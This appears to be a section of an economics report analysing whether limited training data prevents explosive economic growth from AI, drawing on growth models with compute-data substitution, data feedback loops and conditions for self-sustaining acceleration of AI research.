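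Training doesn't use data up, so a fixed dataset is more like farmland than oil. The same text can train later models, and several developers can use it at once. When Villalobos and colleagues write of developers fully using the stock, they mean that a training dataset will be as large as the supply, not that the text will be gone. With σ below 1, output levels off instead of falling to zero. At σ = 1, growing compute can raise output forever with any positive exponent on compute.

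Because data can be reused, data-augmenting progress is also more valuable than equivalent efficiency gains in using oil. A more efficient engine gets more work only from the remaining oil, whereas a better training method gets more from the whole dataset, including documents that earlier models trained on.

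## Does limited data rule out explosive growth?

Limited data rules out endlessly accelerating growth only if σ is below 1 and the supply of data responds weakly to output. Even then, growth can speed up a great deal for a while. The projections so far took the growth of compute as given. But AI produces income, which pays for more compute, and this feedback makes explosive growth possible.

"Explosive" can mean growth of 30% a year or more, or growth whose rate keeps rising. In a model, the second kind can reach infinite output in a finite time. No real economy could produce infinite output, so the result only means that growth accelerates until something outside the model stops it.

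### A model with feedback

Let output again be a CES function of compute and unique data, with returns to scale of k:

Y = [a × C^ρ + (1 − a) × U^ρ]^(k/ρ)

Suppose that a fixed share b of output goes into new compute, and that old compute never wears out:

growth of C per year = b × Y ÷ C

When compute increases by 1%, output increases by a percentage equal to k times the weight on compute. If that product is above 1, output rises faster than compute, so the growth rate of compute goes up, and if it is below 1, the growth rate goes down.

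With fixed data and σ below 1, the weight on compute falls toward zero as compute grows. The product of this weight and k therefore eventually drops below 1, however large k is, and output stays under the same kind of ceiling as without feedback. At Zhang and Zhang's values (σ of 0.83 and k of 1.3) and equal starting weights, the product starts at 0.65, so growth slows from the beginning.

With a larger k, growth speeds up at first. If σ = 0.83, the weights are equal, k = 3 and compute starts out growing 30% a year, its growth rate rises for about seven years to a peak of 70%, by which time compute has grown 32-fold. The rate stays above 30% until compute has grown more than a thousandfold. These are continuous rates, and a k of 3 is only an illustration. The ceiling rules out endless acceleration, but this path would still count as explosive growth by the 30% definition.

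At σ = 1, the weight on compute stays at a, so growth keeps accelerating if k × a is above 1. If compute and data have equal weights, k must be above 2. With σ above 1, the weight on compute rises toward 1, so any k above 1 is eventually enough for growth to accelerate.

#### Letting data grow with output

Now suppose that each unit of output also adds a fixed amount of new data. Compute and data then approach a steady ratio, whatever their starting amounts, because the same output adds to both. At a steady ratio, output is proportional to C^k, so growth accelerates if k is above 1 and slows if k is below 1. This holds for any elasticity, even under fixed proportions, because neither input falls behind the other.

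The yearly addition to data might also rise with output, but less than proportionally. Let r be the percentage by which this addition rises when output rises 1%. The table gives the condition for growth to accelerate indefinitely.

| σ | Fixed data | Data responds partly (r between 0 and 1) | Data responds one for one (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | impossible | k × r above 1 | k above 1 |
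| 1 | k × a above 1 | k × (a + (1 − a) × r) above 1 | k above 1 |
| Above 1 | k above 1 | k above 1 | k above 1 |

The elasticity is therefore decisive only when the supply of data is limited. If σ is below 1 and k is 1.3, growth can accelerate endlessly only if r is above 0.77. It cannot do so if data grows at a fixed rate regardless of output, as web text roughly does. If data grew by 3% a year, output growth would settle at about 4%.

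The thresholds for r are probably too strict for language models, because text can grow more slowly than compute on the Chinchilla path without becoming scarce.

### When economic activity produces the data

Economists have built growth models in which data is a by-product of production, and they disagree about whether data can sustain growth. In *A Model of the Data Economy*, Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026) study firms that use records of past transactions to predict things such as demand or supply problems. Better predictions improve a firm's products, which increases sales and generates more data. When data is scarce, this loop produces increasing returns, and a new firm may sell at a loss to collect data.

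Diminishing returns take over later. In the model, the quality of a product depends on the square of the firm's prediction error, which on average is

1/(precision of the firm's knowledge) + (variance of what nobody can predict)

If each observation adds one unit of precision, going from 1 to 10 observations reduces the error by 0.9, and going from 10 to 100 reduces it by only 0.09. No amount of data removes the second term. Old data also loses value because conditions change.

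Output therefore levels off even though data grows with it. In the feedback model's terms, k starts above 1 and then falls. Farboodi and Veldkamp show that data alone could sustain growth only if perfect predictions made output infinite and nothing relevant to production were truly random. They find both conditions implausible. But they say data can sustain growth if firms use it for research, because each improvement in technology then builds on earlier ones.

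*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) reaches the opposite result for data that trains AI. In its model, the economy has many tasks that either people or machines can do. Performing a task adds to the data about it, and machines' productivity at that task is proportional to D^η, where D is the accumulated data and η is between 0 and 1. With a fixed stock of machines, automation is slow, and people keep doing a shrinking group of tasks for a very long time. When output can also pay for more machines, growth explodes in finite time, even if tasks are strong complements, returns to data diminish steeply and machines wear out quickly.

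A simplified version in which machines do everything shows why. Output is roughly D^η × K, where D is the stock of data and K is the stock of machines. Both grow with output, and doubling both multiplies output by 2^(1 + η), so returns to scale are above 1 for any positive η. The formula also sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between data and machines, to 1, but a lower σ wouldn't prevent the explosion because data accumulates.

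The two models differ mainly in what happens when data is abundant: perfect prediction has limited value in the first, while productivity rises forever as data accumulates in the second. Farboodi and colleagues base the second model on the Chinchilla law, but this requires what they call a substantial assumption, that productivity is inversely related to the loss. They also leave out the irreducible part of the loss. Scaling laws can't settle the disagreement, because they predict loss and not the economic value of reducing it. The choice of output measure doesn't affect σ, but it does affect k, so it can determine whether growth explodes.

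### Feedback through AI research

AI can also speed up its own development by helping researchers find better training methods. Cunningham and colleagues combine this feedback loop with the economic one and ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without growth in outside inputs, such as the number of human researchers. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

In their model, a system's capabilities depend on training compute, data and algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. More capable systems raise output, which pays for compute and data, and they also help improve the algorithms. Each effect has an elasticity:

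- v is the percentage rise in output from 1% higher capabilities.
- e_T, e_D and e_A are the percentage rises in capabilities from 1% more training compute, data and algorithmic efficiency.
- x_M, x_E and x_I are the percentage rises in the pace of algorithmic improvement from 1% higher model capabilities, 1% more compute for experiments and 1% more compute for running AI researchers.
- q is the percentage rise in that pace from 1% higher algorithmic efficiency. The formula requires it to be below 1.

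In this notation, progress accelerates on its own if

v × (e_T + e_D) + e_A × [x_M + v × (x_E + x_I)] ÷ (1 − q) > 1

The first part is the loop in which output funds training compute and data. The second covers better algorithms that come from more capable models and more research compute. Without algorithmic progress, only the first part remains. If output also rises in proportion to capabilities (v = 1), the condition becomes e_T + e_D > 1. For a CES function, the two elasticities add up to k, so this is the same condition as in the simple model.

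#### What changes when data does not accumulate

The formula assumes that 1% more output raises the yearly additions to compute and data by 1% each. If data doesn't accumulate, the term v × e_D drops out. If additions to data respond only partly to output, the term becomes v × r × e_D.

Fixed data also has an indirect effect, which is larger than the direct one in the long run. Every remaining term contains either e_T or e_A. With σ below 1, e_T falls toward zero as compute outgrows data. If better algorithms act only like extra compute, e_A falls toward zero too, and the condition for acceleration eventually fails no matter how much AI speeds up research. Acceleration could last only if better algorithms also kept making each token more valuable.

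Whether data responds one for one depends on the kind of data. An AI company with twice the revenue can pay for twice as many expert demonstrations, and a product with twice the users produces about twice the feedback, but doubling revenue or users doesn't double the supply of old books and web pages. Cunningham and colleagues note that there are hardly any estimates of what AI companies spend on data, so the one-for-one assumption is hard to check against their budgets.

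The answer can also differ between one firm and the whole economy. In Zhang and Zhang's model, where users' feedback becomes training data, a firm that gains data faster than its existing data loses value can take the whole market. But some of the new data comes from customers who would otherwise have used a rival, and this source runs out once the firm has them all.

#### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues also make a rough calculation with existing figures. They leave out the economic loops, which they expect to be slower, and multiply three numbers:

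- The return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
- The response of research effort to better AI is unknown.
- The response of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency is about 6.5. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. A 1% rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.

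The product exceeds 1 if the unknown number is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more ECI point would have to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual productivity gain at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Studies from around that time found no clear productivity gain from AI, while Anthropic's engineers more recently reported a fourfold gain, which works out to 9% for each of the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is probably too high, so the true value would be even further below the threshold. But they also expect the gain per point to keep rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

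#### Would the threshold stay at 15%?

This conclusion depends on the 6.5 staying the same as AI improves. ECI scores have risen in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of training compute over many orders of magnitude, so Cunningham and colleagues put the "superelasticity," the percentage change in the 6.5 when efficiency rises 1%, close to zero. Their main caveat is the dependence on scale that Gundlach and colleagues found.

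Datasets were growing along with compute throughout that period, so the straight line shows the effect of both and is weak evidence about what happens when only compute grows. The next table uses the Chinchilla law to give a rough answer. The calculation is this report's own, and it assumes that both exponents are 0.35, each token is used once, better algorithms act only like extra compute, and ECI keeps the same relationship to the loss that it has had on the compute-optimal path.

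| Effective compute since data stopped growing | ECI points from doubling it again | Threshold per ECI point, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| No growth yet | 4.5 | 0.15 |
| 10-fold | 2.8 | 0.25 |
| 100-fold | 1.5 | 0.46 |
| 1,000-fold | 0.7 | 0.94 |

The threshold doesn't change at the moment data stops growing, because the first extra compute is as useful as before. After effective compute grows a thousandfold, which takes five years at a fourfold increase per year, each ECI point would have to multiply research effort by about 2.6. The superelasticity would start at about −0.18 and move toward −0.35. Further compute could add at most about 26 points in total. That is more than the 16 points between the two Claude models, so a data shortage would leave room for considerable progress before the ceiling mattered.

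Repeating text would delay the rise in the threshold, and methods that get more from each token could prevent it. A data shortage might also shift research toward such methods. Cunningham and colleagues similarly suggest that developers found algorithms suited to large training runs because compute was growing quickly, and that they would look for different ones if that growth stopped. But their paper also mentions Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress has been progress in data. On that view, past gains in efficiency depended on better data and might not continue without it.

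### From better AI to faster economic growth

Even if data limits how capable AI becomes, developers can still run more copies of it, which takes compute but no new training data. Limited data therefore prevents explosive growth through this route only if it keeps AI from learning to do enough of the work that people do.

#### The arguments for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, review three arguments, all of which start from AI that can do most or all human work. One relies on increasing returns. Today, investment can add machines and ideas but not people. If AI replaces people, investment can add workers too, and the extra output pays for more of everything. In their version, output is A × K^β, where A is technology, K is capital including AI, and β measures the returns to capital. Growth keeps accelerating if

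β + (returns to research) > 1

The returns to research are about 0.32 for the US economy, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Growth therefore accelerates only if β is above 0.68, which allows for some fixed inputs such as land. If data were the only fixed input, it could account for up to 32% of output without preventing acceleration. But data's share stays constant only if σ = 1. If σ is below 1, the share rises as compute outgrows data, and eventually passes 32%.

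Another argument for explosive growth doesn't depend on better technology or increasing returns. Growth can exceed 30% a year if the hardware for one digital worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that the economy saves. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the cost at about $15,000, based on the price of AI hardware and a guess at how much computation the human brain does. At that cost, the economy would have to save about 20% of its output, which many countries have done. This growth would be fast but steady, and AI wouldn't have to keep improving once it could do the work. A fixed dataset therefore wouldn't rule it out, as long as the dataset was enough to train such a system.

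Finally, automating many tasks within a few years could cause a temporary surge in output. Erdil and Besiroglu also examine nine objections, including regulation and shortages of inputs such as land and energy, and conclude that none is decisive. They give about even odds that widespread automation followed by explosive growth will happen this century, but warn against high confidence in that estimate.

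#### Weak links

The main opposing argument comes from a 2017 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, growth in that model can explode if AI automates research, but it can also stay limited when nearly everything is automated. This happens when some essential tasks don't become more productive. As the automated tasks get cheaper, spending shifts toward these essential tasks, which then determine how fast the economy grows. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol. Charles Jones later called such tasks weak links and argued that they would make any acceleration slow.

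Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks (as distinct from the one between compute and data) is 0.5. If machines did half of all tasks at no cost and everyone moved to the other half, output would rise fourfold. If machines did 90% of tasks, it would rise a hundredfold. In both cases output would then stop rising unless people got better at the remaining tasks.

The speed of automation matters as much as the maximum gain. A fourfold rise is 4.7% a year if it takes 30 years, and 32% a year if it takes five. Weak links limit the total gain, but a short period of explosive growth remains possible. Simulations with GATE, Epoch AI's economic model, support this. Potlogea and Ho found that growth could exceed 20% a year once AI could do 30% of tasks, and that it passed 30% when AI could do somewhere between 50% and 70%. Strengthening the weak-link effect usually didn't prevent the acceleration.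 But GATE leaves out data, so a data shortage never stops AI from automating a task in these simulations.

If data is what holds automation back, the tasks with the least usable data become the weak links. *Data-Driven Automation* suggests they might not remain so, because people doing these tasks produce the data that later trains machines to replace them. When tasks are complements, the economy also needs a lot of output from the hard ones, which adds to their data. However, the model assumes that doing a task always leaves a usable record. This is reasonable for driving a car full of sensors, but much less clear for a negotiation or a decision whose results take ten years to appear.

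### Narrow and broad acceleration

Limited data is less of an obstacle in some fields than in others, so AI could accelerate in a few of them without accelerating everywhere. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Their condition for accelerating algorithmic progress depends only on narrow capabilities. Broad capabilities would accelerate too only if better algorithms kept improving them at an undiminished rate, and they cite a shortage of data as one reason this might not happen. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term.

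A narrow acceleration could include mathematics, much of programming and the design of training methods. Computers can check answers in these fields, so the supply of data can grow with compute, as in the right-hand column of the feedback table. A low σ between compute and human text would then not prevent this acceleration.

Factors other than limited data could still rule out explosive growth. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first but nearly stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Human researchers' returns diminished much more slowly. The agents had a clear measure of success and could test as many ideas as their budget allowed, so a shortage of checked data doesn't explain the result.

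An acceleration limited to a few fields would also add less to total output than its speed suggests. If the fields with automatic checks made up 10% of all tasks (an invented figure) and AI did those tasks at no cost, output would rise by only 23%, assuming an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 between tasks.

A broad acceleration needs data from the world. In *Labor, Despite AI*, Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues propose that AI must train on data that workers produce, which would make labor and AI complements. They report that workers in jobs more exposed to AI have gained relative to others. Their claim that AI can't improve by training on its own output is too strong, given the modest gain that Kim and colleagues got from generated text, but it is more plausible for facts that no dataset yet contains. For example, a drug trial takes months or years however much compute a company owns,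 and its results add to the data only when it ends.

Progress could still spread from narrow fields to broad ones. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI system that, while optimizing for benchmarks, discovers an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while in use. This kind of data-augmenting progress would raise the ceiling and make each new observation from a trial or a workplace more useful.
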